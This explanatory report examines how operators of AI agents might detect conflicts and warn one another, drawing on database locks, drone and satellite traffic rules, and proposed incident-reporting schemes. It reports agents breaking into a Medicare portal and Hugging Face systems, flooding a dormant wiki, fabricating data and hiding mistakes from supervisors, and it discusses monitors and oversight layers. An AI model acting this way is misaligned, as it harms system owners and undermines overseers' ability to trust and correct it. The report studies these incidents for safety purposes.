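The figures do show that conflicts are common when agents work in the same repository at once. They probably underestimate how common, because Git compares text and can't detect when one agent changes what a function does while another writes new code that relies on the old behaviour. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) describes a test for such cases. The test uses tasks built around 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework, and designed so that two changes would each work alone but might fail together. The combined changes failed 97 percent of the time. When an agent received an ideal message about the other change, it avoided 82 percent of those failures.

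The 97 percent is high because the designers built the tasks to interfere with each other. They found few unresolved cases among real changes that people had already reviewed. The 82 percent is more relevant to a warning system because it suggests that an accurate message is often enough for an agent to repair its own work, although real messages would be less accurate than an ideal one.

Lyu and colleagues also created conflicts on purpose. They took ten tasks from existing tests, five involving office work and five involving server management, and gave each a second agent whose task would interfere with the first. They ran every pair ten times under each method of coordination. Without any coordination, only 13 percent of the runs ended correctly, so agents rarely escaped a conflict by luck. Because every pair was designed to conflict, this result doesn't measure how often tasks conflict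 in ordinary use.

### Locks on shared resources

Databases have dealt with the same problem for half a century without predicting what any program will do. The usual method is to lock whatever a program is using:

1. Before reading something, a program takes a shared lock on it. Others may still read it, but they can't change it.
2. Before changing something, a program takes an exclusive lock, and everyone else has to wait.
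3. The program keeps its locks until it has finished.

If two programs each wait for something the other has locked, neither can continue. This is a deadlock, and the database breaks it by cancelling one of the programs, undoing its changes and starting it again.

An alternative is to let programs work without locks and check for conflicts at the end. If a program read data that another program has since changed, the database discards the first program's work and that program starts again. This is efficient when conflicts are rare and repeating the work takes little time or computation.

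Neither method suits agents well. A database program may finish in milliseconds, but an agent may hold its locks for minutes or hours. Agents also lock a lot of data because they read far more than they need, such as a whole codebase. Starting again means paying for all the model's work a second time.

Lyu and colleagues therefore tested a third method, in which the software notifies an agent of changes to anything it has read. The agent decides whether a change matters and, if so, repairs only the affected part of its work. The table gives averages over their ten pairs of tasks.

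| Method | What happens in a conflict | Speed, compared with agents taking turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Nothing | About 1.5 times | 13 percent correct |
| Locks | One agent waits | 1.04 times | Far more correct, with 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Check at the end | One agent starts again | 0.93 times | Far more correct, with 0.95 restarts per run |
| Notify and repair | The affected agent corrects its work | 1.4 times | Within 5 percent of taking turns |

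Notifying agents of each other's changes is not enough to prevent harmful interactions. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, another has to set y to half of x, and both numbers start at 8. The first sets x to 4, and the second sets y to 2. The first learns that y has changed and sets x to 1, so the second sets y to 0.5, and so on without end. If the agents had taken turns, they would have finished after one step each. Lyu and colleagues prevent this loop by ranking the agents before they start. Only the lower-ranked agent has to adjust to the other's changes, so the corrections stop.

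The software must also be able to undo an action that an agent takes out of order. Some actions, such as sending an email or making certain payments, can't be undone, so the system holds them back until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

The results are encouraging for alerts because the agents used the notifications well. An agent misjudged whether a change mattered to its task in only five of the hundred runs. But all actions had to pass through the same software, which also decided which agent had priority, and rival operators may not accept those conditions. When agents belong to different operators, the host of the shared resource, such as a bank or a code-hosting service, is best placed to provide this software.

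### Plans that operators declare in advance

Locks take effect when an agent reaches the resource, which leaves operators no time to rearrange their work. Drone traffic management gives more notice by comparing plans before drones take off. *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, from CANSO, an industry body for air traffic services, explains that operators declare which blocks of airspace a drone will occupy and when. If two blocks overlap in space and time, the operators or their service providers negotiate or give one flight priority.

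A technical standard from the standards organisation ASTM (2022) divides this work among service suppliers that act for drone operators. The suppliers look for overlapping plans and monitor whether flights keep to their plans. The standard also specifies a discovery service, which helps suppliers find other plans for the same area. Other operators need to know when a drone leaves its declared block, and ASTM's *New Standard Will Help Satisfy Traffic Management Requirements for Drones* lists awareness of such flights among the standard's aims.

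The method depends on the drone pilot staying inside the declared block, and on someone noticing if the pilot leaves it. It doesn't require anyone to predict what the pilot will decide.

Agents could likewise declare the resources they will use. Suppose a small company has $50,000 in a bank account. Its accounting firm runs an agent that pays suppliers, and a separate financial service runs an agent that moves spare cash into savings. Each operator sends the bank its agent's plan.

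| | Payments agent | Savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Will read | The balance | The balance |
| Will change | The balance, by paying out 30,000 dollars | The balance, by moving out 40,000 dollars |
| Declared period | 14:00 to 14:20 | 14:10 to 14:15 |

Each plan is safe on its own. But suppose the payments agent reads the balance of 50,000 dollars at 14:02 and starts checking invoices. At 14:12 the savings agent reads the same balance and moves 40,000 dollars out of the account. At 14:16 the payments agent pays out 30,000 dollars. The account is now overdrawn by 20,000 dollars, even though both agents followed their instructions and neither operator wanted this.

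The bank can find the conflict with a simple rule. Let R be the set of resources that a plan reads, W the set that it changes, s its start and e its end. Plans A and B conflict if one of them changes something the other uses, and each starts before the other ends:

[W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) ≠ ∅ or W(B) ∩ R(A) ≠ ∅] and s(A) < e(B) and s(B) < e(A)

Here ∩ means "what both sets contain", ∪ means "everything in either set", and ∅ is the empty set. Both plans change the balance, and their times overlap because 14:00 is before 14:15 and 14:10 is before 14:20. The bank can warn both operators as soon as it has the two plans, perhaps hours ahead. If the savings agent waits until 14:20, the account will hold 20,000 dollars, and its operator's rules can determine how much of that to move.

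The rule would also flag the pair if the account held 500,000 dollars, even though the overlap would then be harmless. If the plans state the amounts, the bank can compare the total of 70,000 dollars with the balance and drop the warning. More detailed plans therefore reduce needless warnings, but they require operators to reveal more.

Unlike a drone traffic service, which can't hold a drone inside its declared block, the bank can refuse any change that an agent's operator hasn't declared. Operators could also back their plans with what Chan and colleagues call commitment devices, such as a deposit held by a third party, which an operator might lose if its agent departed from the plan. Chan and colleagues note that software can enforce such a promise only if it has reliable data on whether the promise has been kept. The bank's records would provide that data.

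### How far declared plans can replace prediction

Declared plans have to be complete and precise, but Lyu and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to know in advance what an agent will change, because it works out its plan as it goes. Plans also have to include what an agent will read. In the case of the copied service, the two agents changed different things, so comparing only their planned changes would have found no conflict.

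Instructions can make agents' plans more precise. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents working on separate versions of the code that would later be combined. It found that many agents didn't coordinate until they had started writing code, and that their messages were too vague. When the instructions explained the situation and required exact line numbers, most agents coordinated while planning, and fewer of their changes overlapped.

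An operator that can't be precise could declare a wider range of resources or a longer period, but then more plans would overlap. If two agents each pick a random five-minute period in an eight-hour day, the periods overlap about 2 percent of the time. One-hour periods overlap about 27 percent of the time. Vague plans produce too many warnings, whereas poor tracking data in orbit can hide a real danger.

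Alternatively, an agent could declare one step at a time, since its next action is usually settled even if its tenth isn't. The declarations would be accurate, but they would give seconds or minutes of warning, compared with about a week for satellites, so only automated systems could respond in time.

A more basic objection is that agents follow no known dynamics. A satellite coasts along a predictable path nearly all the time, but an agent can change course at every step. Reid and colleagues note that a group of agents can start from the same state and end differently each time. Agents also adapt to one another, and no organisation can inspect the others' agents well enough to simulate them. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. On this view, a forecast of how two operators' agents will affect each other would be little better than a guess.

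This is a strong objection to forecasting behaviour, but the bank instead compared two declarations and could refuse any action that didn't match them. Drone pilots and database programs don't follow known dynamics either, and both methods work for them. How useful these methods are for agents depends on whether the agents' tasks can be confined to declared resources without losing most of their value. That seems realistic for payments, bookings and scheduled database changes, because such tasks are already narrow. It seems much less realistic for an agent told to fix whatever is wrong with a company's servers.

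Critics could reply that a shared warning system is hardly necessary in these narrow domains. The bank could lock the account for a few minutes without telling either operator about the other. A code hosting service can try combining two changes in a separate copy to see whether they conflict, as Xu and colleagues did. A warning helps when an agent can't easily wait or start again, when the resource is a live system that nobody can copy, or when a task depends on several hosts. For example, an agent that books a venue on one website and flights on another may conflict with a second agent on either site, and neither host can see the whole plan.

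Outside the narrow domains, statistics might give a rough forecast, just as insurers estimate how many cars will crash without knowing which ones. A code host could use past conflict rates to decide which pairs of changes to check first. But these rates may soon be out of date. Codex made about 65 percent of the pull requests that Xu and colleagues examined, and Claude Code made about 1 percent. The census of public code for December 2025 to April 2026 attributed half of agents' saved changes to Claude Code. The two studies counted different things, but the mix of agents had evidently changed a great deal, so a conflict rate measured on the earlier mix may not hold for the later one.

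Better records would help keep the estimates current. Orbital analysts can compare each prediction with the satellite's later position. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases of AI incidents contain mainly dramatic failures, while organisations seldom report the subtler ones they discover internally. Until operators or hosts pool those cases, nobody can check how often a predicted agent conflict would have caused harm.

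## What operators would report to each other, and when

Operators can warn each other even about harm that nobody predicted, as long as somebody notices it. But a warning is far more useful while an agent is still deleting files than a month later, and most schemes that companies and governments have designed for agents operate after the harm has happened.

### Alerts before, during and after the harm

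An advance alert is a warning about predicted harm. The CDM is one example, and a bank could also send an alert if it found two clashing plans for the same account. An advance alert gives the recipient time to choose the least disruptive way to avoid the harm, such as delaying one agent for ten minutes.

A live alert concerns harm already under way. Satellite operators have little use for one, but a code host that saw two agents repeatedly restoring the same file could message both agents' operators and prevent most of the damage.

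An after-the-event alert comes when the harm is over, but the recipient can still repair the damage, fix the weakness the agent exploited and search its own records for similar cases.

Live alerts exist mainly inside single companies. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns developers that a flag is only a reason to review what the agent did, and that the service can miss problems or flag legitimate work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes incident reporting that both agents and people could use. An agent could then report another's misbehaviour within seconds, without waiting for a person to notice.

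Other schemes mostly collect reports of past events. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs an exchange in which trusted contributors share AI incidents. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a tool that is meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. People often report a flaw to only one company even when it affects many. When the tool was released in July, it delivered reports to just a few organisations.

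*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among many parties, while incident reporting is formal notice to a government authority. A satellite operator receives a third kind of communication, a message about its own satellite that it can act on.

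### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed plan that includes such messages is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

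Members would report any case where an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. They would also report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an operator whose agent mistook a real system for a simulated one would still have to report the incident. The rule matters because agents have broken out of security tests and into real companies' systems.

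The draft also covers certain near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and notes that as of July 2025 experts had not agreed on what counts as an AI incident. Near misses are harder to define for agents than for satellites, because nobody can measure how close an agent came to doing damage.

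Members would have to keep the agent's prompts, traces and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. They would then have to meet a series of deadlines, including a 72-hour one reported by Cybersecurity Dive and others reported by Axios.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
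| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Only the notices to affected organisations and customers resemble a CDM. The later reports would help SAFE find recurring failures and recommend controls. SAFE might also publish detection rules that other companies could run on their own systems.

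SAFE would leave out many agent conflicts. Two agents with authorized access could undo each other's changes to a codebase all night, or together overdraw a company's bank account, without leaking anything. As Axios describes the draft, operators wouldn't clearly have to report either harm, although telling each other about them could be useful.

The designers took NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison mixes up two separate parts of aviation safety. NASA's system collects voluntary written accounts from pilots and others, while accident investigators use flight recorders.

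The difference affects what companies risk by taking part. TinyFish, a software vendor, notes in its newsletter that NASA's staff remove identities before a report enters the database. The SAFE draft lets regulators and affected parties use their legal rights, so someone suing a company could demand the records it had kept for SAFE. The draft also has no safe harbour, meaning it doesn't promise that companies won't be penalised for what they disclose. TinyFish expects companies to hold back as a result.

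The alliance is relying instead on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Nvidia's Julien Soriano says there has been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the break-ins that prompted the draft, were not members when the alliance published it.

In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. A news search of the following months found no final version and no sign that anyone had begun reporting under it.

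### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 depended on its own view of what was worth reporting. In July it announced that its agents had breached parts of Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Hugging Face hosts AI models. OpenAI did not announce that its agents had also been writing to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed this in September, after finding about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

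OpenAI replied that it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended). It also said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

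Almost any test for abnormal activity would have triggered a live alert in this case, because a site that normally receives two edits a year received 17,000 posts. But a dormant wiki may have nobody to send or read the alert.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, together with six more cases. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid mistakes from the people supervising them. All six came from the previous six months, while the systems were still in development. Fortune (2026) had already reported that some safety researchers were sceptical of a voluntary framework.

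Publishing cases months later helps researchers, but it does little for whoever owns the system an agent has entered. Outsiders also cannot tell how complete the published record is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers 21 cases from the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The paper says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

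### The Medicare breach as a test

In November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about one of OpenAI's cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

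OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They read the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the government was angry about the delay.

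If OpenAI had belonged to SAFE and the deadlines had run from the day it recorded the breach, its confidential report to SAFE would have been due four business days later, on 18 August. The draft sets no fixed deadline for telling the affected organisation, but OpenAI could reasonably have told it by the same date.

| Stage | Time it took | Effect of a duty like SAFE's |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days | None, because OpenAI didn't know |
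| From the record to the email | 29 days | About 23 days shorter |
| From the email to the first reading | A day and a half | None, unless the agency had a staffed contact |
| From the first reading to confirmation | 4 days | Perhaps shorter, with evidence attached |

Services Australia would then have heard after 60 days instead of 83. The agent had long since finished, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had taken patients' records or kept its access. The earlier warning would still have improved security, because anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it during those 23 days.

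OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog's summary of the case. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised for its handling of the matter in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Satellite screeners avoid this kind of delay by sending a rough CDM about a week before a predicted close approach and replacing it as the data improve.

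OpenAI didn't know about the breach for 54 days, and no reporting duty could have shortened that time. Its security team found the breach by searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. This is a good argument for sending alerts after an incident, because a company that learns how one agent misbehaved knows what to look for in its own logs.

The best chance of a live alert came when the agent failed to get the institute's data. If the institute had noticed the attempt and known whose agent it was, it could have contacted OpenAI before the agent moved on to Medicare, though it might have had only minutes.

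### What an agent alert would contain

The CDM offers a starting point for a message about agents, although several of its fields need replacing.

A conjunction data message (CDM) gives a catalogue number for each object. An agent alert would give the identifier of each instance and of any agent that started it. The sender will often know only an account name or internet address, so the format should accept those and mark them as unconfirmed.

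Where a conjunction warning gives the positions of two satellites, the sender of an agent warning would name the affected file, account or service, say what the agent read or changed there, and state whether anyone can undo it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia included much of this information. It named a Medicare statistics page and said the model had read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file on the server.

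An agent's activity may still be going on when the alert is sent, unlike a conjunction, which has a single time of closest approach. The alert would therefore give the first and last known actions and say whether the activity is continuing. It would also record when the sender found out, so that others could measure delays like OpenAI's. The alert's times would need a time zone, because published accounts of the Medicare breach use both 18 June, the date in San Francisco, and 19 June, the date in Canberra.

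Confidence is the hardest field to fill in. A conjunction data message includes covariances that let the recipient calculate the probability of a collision, and no tested equivalent exists for agents. A sender could at least separate what it observed from what it inferred or only suspects. Recipients could also record how often each sender's alerts proved right, which would in time give them a rough probability that a new alert is right.

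The evidence field would serve the same purpose as the tracking details in a CDM. The sender could include a few lines of the activity log and a hash of the rest. The hash would let an investigator check later that nobody had altered the log, without requiring the sender to reveal all of it now. The sender could also add the agent's written reasoning, but this may be weaker evidence than it used to be. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its newer model Astra.

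Finally, each side needs a contact who answers alerts. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence in its email of 10 September, but the agency first asked the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. A message number would let the sender correct an early alert, as in a CDM.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and two standards bodies are considering building on it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, objects that the framework lacks information needed for security cases. The article treats security incidents as intentional acts by an attacker and other incidents as accidents. The Medicare breach was a break-in that nobody had ordered, so it fits neither group well. Alerts can avoid this problem by describing what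 the agent did and leaving the question of intent for later.

### How many alerts would be false

An alert with every field filled in may still be wrong, and when harm is rare, false alerts can outnumber true ones. Suppose agents from different operators interact a million times a day, and ten of those interactions are harmful. A detector that catches 90 percent of the harmful interactions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would send nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day.

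The chance that a given alert is true follows from Bayes' rule:

P(harm given an alert) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of interactions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful ones that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. With p = 0.00001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the result is about 0.0009, or one true alert in 1,112. Lowering f would help much more than raising d, because even a perfect catch rate would add only one true alert a day.

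| Harmless interactions flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10,000 | 9 | 0.09 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 9 | 8 percent |
| 9 in a million | About 9 | 9 | 50 percent |

If each alert went to one of a thousand equally busy operators, each operator would receive about ten alerts a day and wait 111 days, on average, for a true one. Staff would probably stop reading them long before then. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 830 hours of work a day across all the operators.

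Satellite screening deals with a similar problem by discarding most pairs of objects before doing detailed calculations. A host could do the same with agents by checking only those that use the same resource at the same time. If this cut the million interactions to 1,000 and kept all ten harmful ones, the same detector would send nine true alerts and about ten false ones. This would reduce false alerts as much as making the detector a thousand times less prone to them, but the detector would miss any harmful interaction that the filter discarded.

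A second check also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two checks of the same quality would leave about eight true alerts and 100 false ones, and a third would leave about seven true alerts and one false one. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap. For example, every detector may flag a large but legitimate clean-up of old files as a disaster.

Waiting can also make a warning more certain. A code host that alerts operators the first time two agents reverse each other's changes will send many false alarms. By the tenth reversal, an alert will seldom be wrong, and the operators will have lost only a little work. This kind of waiting isn't possible when an agent is wiring money abroad.

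The number of false alerts an operator can tolerate depends on what each response costs. Many satellite operators manoeuvre at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, far lower than the 1 in 1,112 in the example, because a manoeuvre costs little compared with losing a satellite and filling its orbit with debris. By the same reasoning, an agent's operator should respond to a 1-in-1,112 alert only if the harm it could prevent is more than 1,112 times the cost of responding. If a staff check costs five dollars, the harm would have to exceed about 5,600 dollars. An automatic pause of a few seconds might cost a fraction of a cent, so even the noisy detector could be worth having.

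## Who must act on a warning

A satellite operator that receives a collision warning is free to ignore it. If both satellites can manoeuvre, even an accurate warning does not establish which one should move. Operators of AI agents would face the same problem, often with much less time to decide.

### No right of way in orbit

The legal scholar Guoyu Wang told a United Nations symposium in April 2026 that the space treaties don't settle who has right of way, or who must take evasive action, when two countries' satellites may collide. The International Institute of Space Law's summary, *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium* (2026), lists six principles Wang proposes for filling the gap. They include putting the burden on whoever created the risk, giving priority to missions that serve the public, and keeping costs low. The principles can conflict, for example when the satellite that created the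 risk has almost no fuel left.

Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues note in *Exploring the Impact of Compliance with Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* that satellite operators don't even have to answer each other's messages. The danger remains if each waits for the other to move. It can also remain if both move, because two satellites making the same evasive manoeuvre may end up in each other's way again, as Silverstein (2023) warns in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*.

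Operators may also disagree about whether there is any danger. China told the UN that it had moved its space station twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites, and the United States replied that no satellite had come close enough to endanger the station. Silverstein suggests that the two countries may have used different thresholds, instruments or methods. A right-of-way rule would not have settled the dispute, because it helps only when both sides agree that someone should move.

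The UN has sometimes acted as a go-between. *In space traffic coordination, the biggest challenge may be coordination*, from isstracker.pl, reports that an American operator asked the UN's space office for help after a Chinese operator ignored repeated messages, and the Chinese satellite then moved. In another case, a Malaysian satellite that couldn't manoeuvre was due to pass 75 metres from a North Korean one. PolicyTracker quotes the office's director saying that North Korea moved its satellite "at the 11th hour".

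The Space Safety Coalition, a group of operators and other organisations, published voluntary rules in 2023. Under these rules, the more manoeuvrable satellite generally moves, and if both are equally capable, their operators have to talk to each other. A draft European law would go further by requiring satellites above 400 kilometres to be able to respond "without delay" to a high-risk alert, according to the legal website eh.at. Governments were still negotiating the law in May 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*.

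Borowitz and colleagues compared the Coalition's rules with two alternatives under which both satellites move. They simulated a month of traffic among about 67,600 objects, including several planned constellations. When half of the satellites did not follow their instructions, the alternatives led to between 8 and 11 expected collisions a year, compared with about one every two years under the Coalition's rules.

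Much of this difference comes from the assumptions. Under the two-mover rules, the simulation kept both satellites still if either failed to move. Under the Coalition's rules, the other satellite moved instead whenever it could. The results therefore support having a backup more strongly than any particular choice of who moves first. A backup also has to find out in time that the first operator hasn't acted.

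### The unread message about Aeolus

In late August 2019, US tracking data showed that ESA's satellite Aeolus might collide with a SpaceX satellite, Starlink 44. The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* explains that SpaceX had lowered Starlink 44 to about 310 kilometres as a propulsion test, which brought it close to Aeolus. The table combines the accounts of ESA (2019) and SpaceX.

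| Date | Estimated chance of collision | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 28 August | About 1 in 50,000 | ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it had no plan to act |
| Thursday 29 August | More than 1 in 10,000 | ESA's threshold was reached that evening, and it prepared a manoeuvre |
| Sunday 1 September | About 1 in 1,000 | ESA decided to move and sent the commands |
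| Monday 2 September | | Aeolus fired its thrusters about 45 minutes before the predicted approach |

SpaceX said that a bug in its on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the later messages, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move (SpacePolicyOnline, *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*). Some reports claimed that SpaceX had refused to move its satellite, but ESA's Holger Krag said that no one was at fault.

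The data showed the risk of collision rising several days ahead, and the warning gave ESA time to act. The failure was in communication between the operators. SpaceX's reply was reasonable when the risk was 1 in 50,000, but it was out of date a day later, and nobody at SpaceX knew that it needed updating.

ESA says the early contact helped because the agency then knew that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. But SpaceX had said only that it had no plan to act at that point. If SpaceX had then seen the new figures and moved the satellite without telling ESA, Aeolus might have manoeuvred to avoid a path that Starlink 44 was no longer following. It would have been safer for SpaceX to say which operator was responsible for moving, and until when.

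### Starlink's policy of moving by default

SpaceX now avoids most of these negotiations by moving its own satellites automatically. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. This was 39 percent more than the 148,696 made in the previous half-year. They made 1,809 of the manoeuvres, about ten a day, to avoid a single Chinese satellite.

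Other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in those six months, apart from cases covered by special agreements. SpaceX uses these agreements when another satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite while the approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time. SpaceX can then still act if the other satellite hasn't moved, or hasn't moved far enough. Both operators know who must act without exchanging messages about every approach.

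Moving by default works well when only one fleet does it. If two fleets follow the policy, both may move at once, so they need a way to announce their plans or divide the responsibility. The commercial service Satcat already offers a protocol, described in its *Rules of the Road*, that assigns responsibility for each conjunction and lets operators signal their plans by uploading ephemerides.

Even a successful manoeuvre leaves a small risk. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that it is about one in a million, and that Starlink may reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027. If every manoeuvre left exactly that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be:

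1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

The true figure is probably lower. SpaceX acts on risks as small as 3 in 10 million, so some of these conjunctions carried a risk below one in a million before the satellite moved. But the calculation shows why a risk that is negligible for one satellite may matter for a whole fleet.

### A probability and the authority to act

In *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, Oktenli (2026) argues that automated systems can blur the difference between estimating a risk and having permission to respond. A manoeuvre uses fuel and may surprise another operator. Two conjunctions with the same probability may need different responses if, for example, one involves a crewed spacecraft or old tracking data.

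Oktenli would separate the evidence about where the objects are, the decision about which response is best, and the authority to carry it out. Operators could approve small, reversible manoeuvres in advance. Larger manoeuvres, and any made when another operator's intentions are unclear, would need stronger evidence, coordination or a person's approval.

Requiring a person to approve every manoeuvre would be difficult, mainly because of delays. Starlink had at most five hours to respond in the 60-metre near miss of late 2025, and the messages about Aeolus went unread for days over a holiday weekend. Staffing would be manageable. At five minutes each, Starlink's manoeuvres would take about 95 hours of work a day, which twelve people could handle.

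Oktenli also argues that a machine's authority should shrink when its data get worse or the operators lose contact. This is hard to reconcile with the case for automation, because sudden emergencies often involve poor data and no reply from the other side. Oktenli answers that the system may still carry out the safest response its operator has approved for such conditions. The operator therefore has to choose that response beforehand, and for a satellite even staying on course may be dangerous.

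### When there are too many warnings to handle

The ability to respond is also limited. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026), in *Averting 'Gravity'*, model what happens when debris creates more work than collision avoidance systems can handle. Each satellite has a fixed capacity for dealing with conjunctions, and each conjunction has a deadline. The chance that the satellite fails to avoid a threatening fragment is:

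α(q) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) · q/(q + Q)

Here q is the number of fragments, α₀ is the failure rate when there is almost no debris, and Q measures the capacity for avoidance. With α₀ at 5 percent and Q at 10, the chance of failure is about 14 percent with one fragment and 53 percent with ten.

Each satellite is destroyed at a rate of α(q) · c · q, where q is the number of fragments, c is how often one fragment threatens one satellite, and α(q) is the probability that a threat causes a collision. Going from one fragment to ten multiplies this rate by about 38, because there are ten times as many threats and each is nearly four times as likely to cause a collision. Every collision adds more fragments, which raises the rate further.

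This feedback can produce two stable states at the same launch rate, one with little debris and one with a lot. If launches rise past a tipping point, the orbit moves to the high-debris state. Returning to the previous launch rate may not reverse this, because the extra debris keeps avoidance unreliable. The table shows how more reliable manoeuvres change the thresholds in their example.

| Basic failure rate | Launch rate at the tipping point | Cut needed to recover | Launch rate after the cut |
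|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.04 | 15 percent | About 1.73 |
| 5 percent | 2.51 | 26 percent | About 1.86 |
| 0.5 percent | 3.19 | 39 percent | About 1.95 |

The units are illustrative, so a launch rate of 2.51 doesn't mean 2.51 satellites a year, and the model doesn't predict when a real orbit would tip. More reliable manoeuvres are still useful, since they allow more launches both before the tipping point and after recovery. But they raise the limit before tipping much more than the limit after recovery, so operators who grow up to the tipping point have further to cut back.

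The number of fragments also rises too late to serve as a warning. After the launch rate passes the tipping point, the number stays low for a while before jumping. This delay is longer when launches grow more slowly, and it about doubles if the launch rate rises an eighth as fast. Gopalan and Honnappa therefore recommend that operators watch the launch rate instead. They also show that a rule cutting launches as fragments accumulate can remove the second stable state.

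They suggest that similar behaviour can occur wherever a safeguard with limited capacity protects against a danger that grows when the safeguard fails. A malicious instruction spreading between agents fits this description because each infected agent creates more alerts, and overloaded staff may miss more of them. Two agents overwriting the same file do not fit it, because their conflict doesn't create further conflicts elsewhere. Operators can also switch off large numbers of agents at once, which they can't do with debris.

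### Who can stop an agent

Several parties can stop an agent, but each controls only part of what it does.

| Party | What it can do | What may remain out of its control |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Reject an action or cancel the task | Sub-agents the user doesn't know about |
| The operator | Pause the instance or withdraw its permissions | Sub-agents that other companies run |
| The website or tool | Block the agent's account or restore an earlier version of the data | The agent's activity elsewhere |
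| The bank or payment network | Hold or reverse a payment | Anything the agent does without paying |

All of these can take effect within seconds if software carries them out, but they may take days if a person has to read an email first.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) proposes oversight layers, which combine monitoring with a way to intervene. For example, if an attacker has hijacked an agent and told it to empty a bank account, the layer could hold the payment until someone approves or rejects it. The user or a manager could make that decision, and a trusted automated system could take over if there are too many requests. The layer could also record who approved an action, which would help establish responsibility.

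An operator can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other company has one, whereas identifiers are useful only if others recognise them. But Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore frequent requests or trust the agent too readily. An AI company may also be reluctant to let users restrict activities that earn it money, such as shopping.

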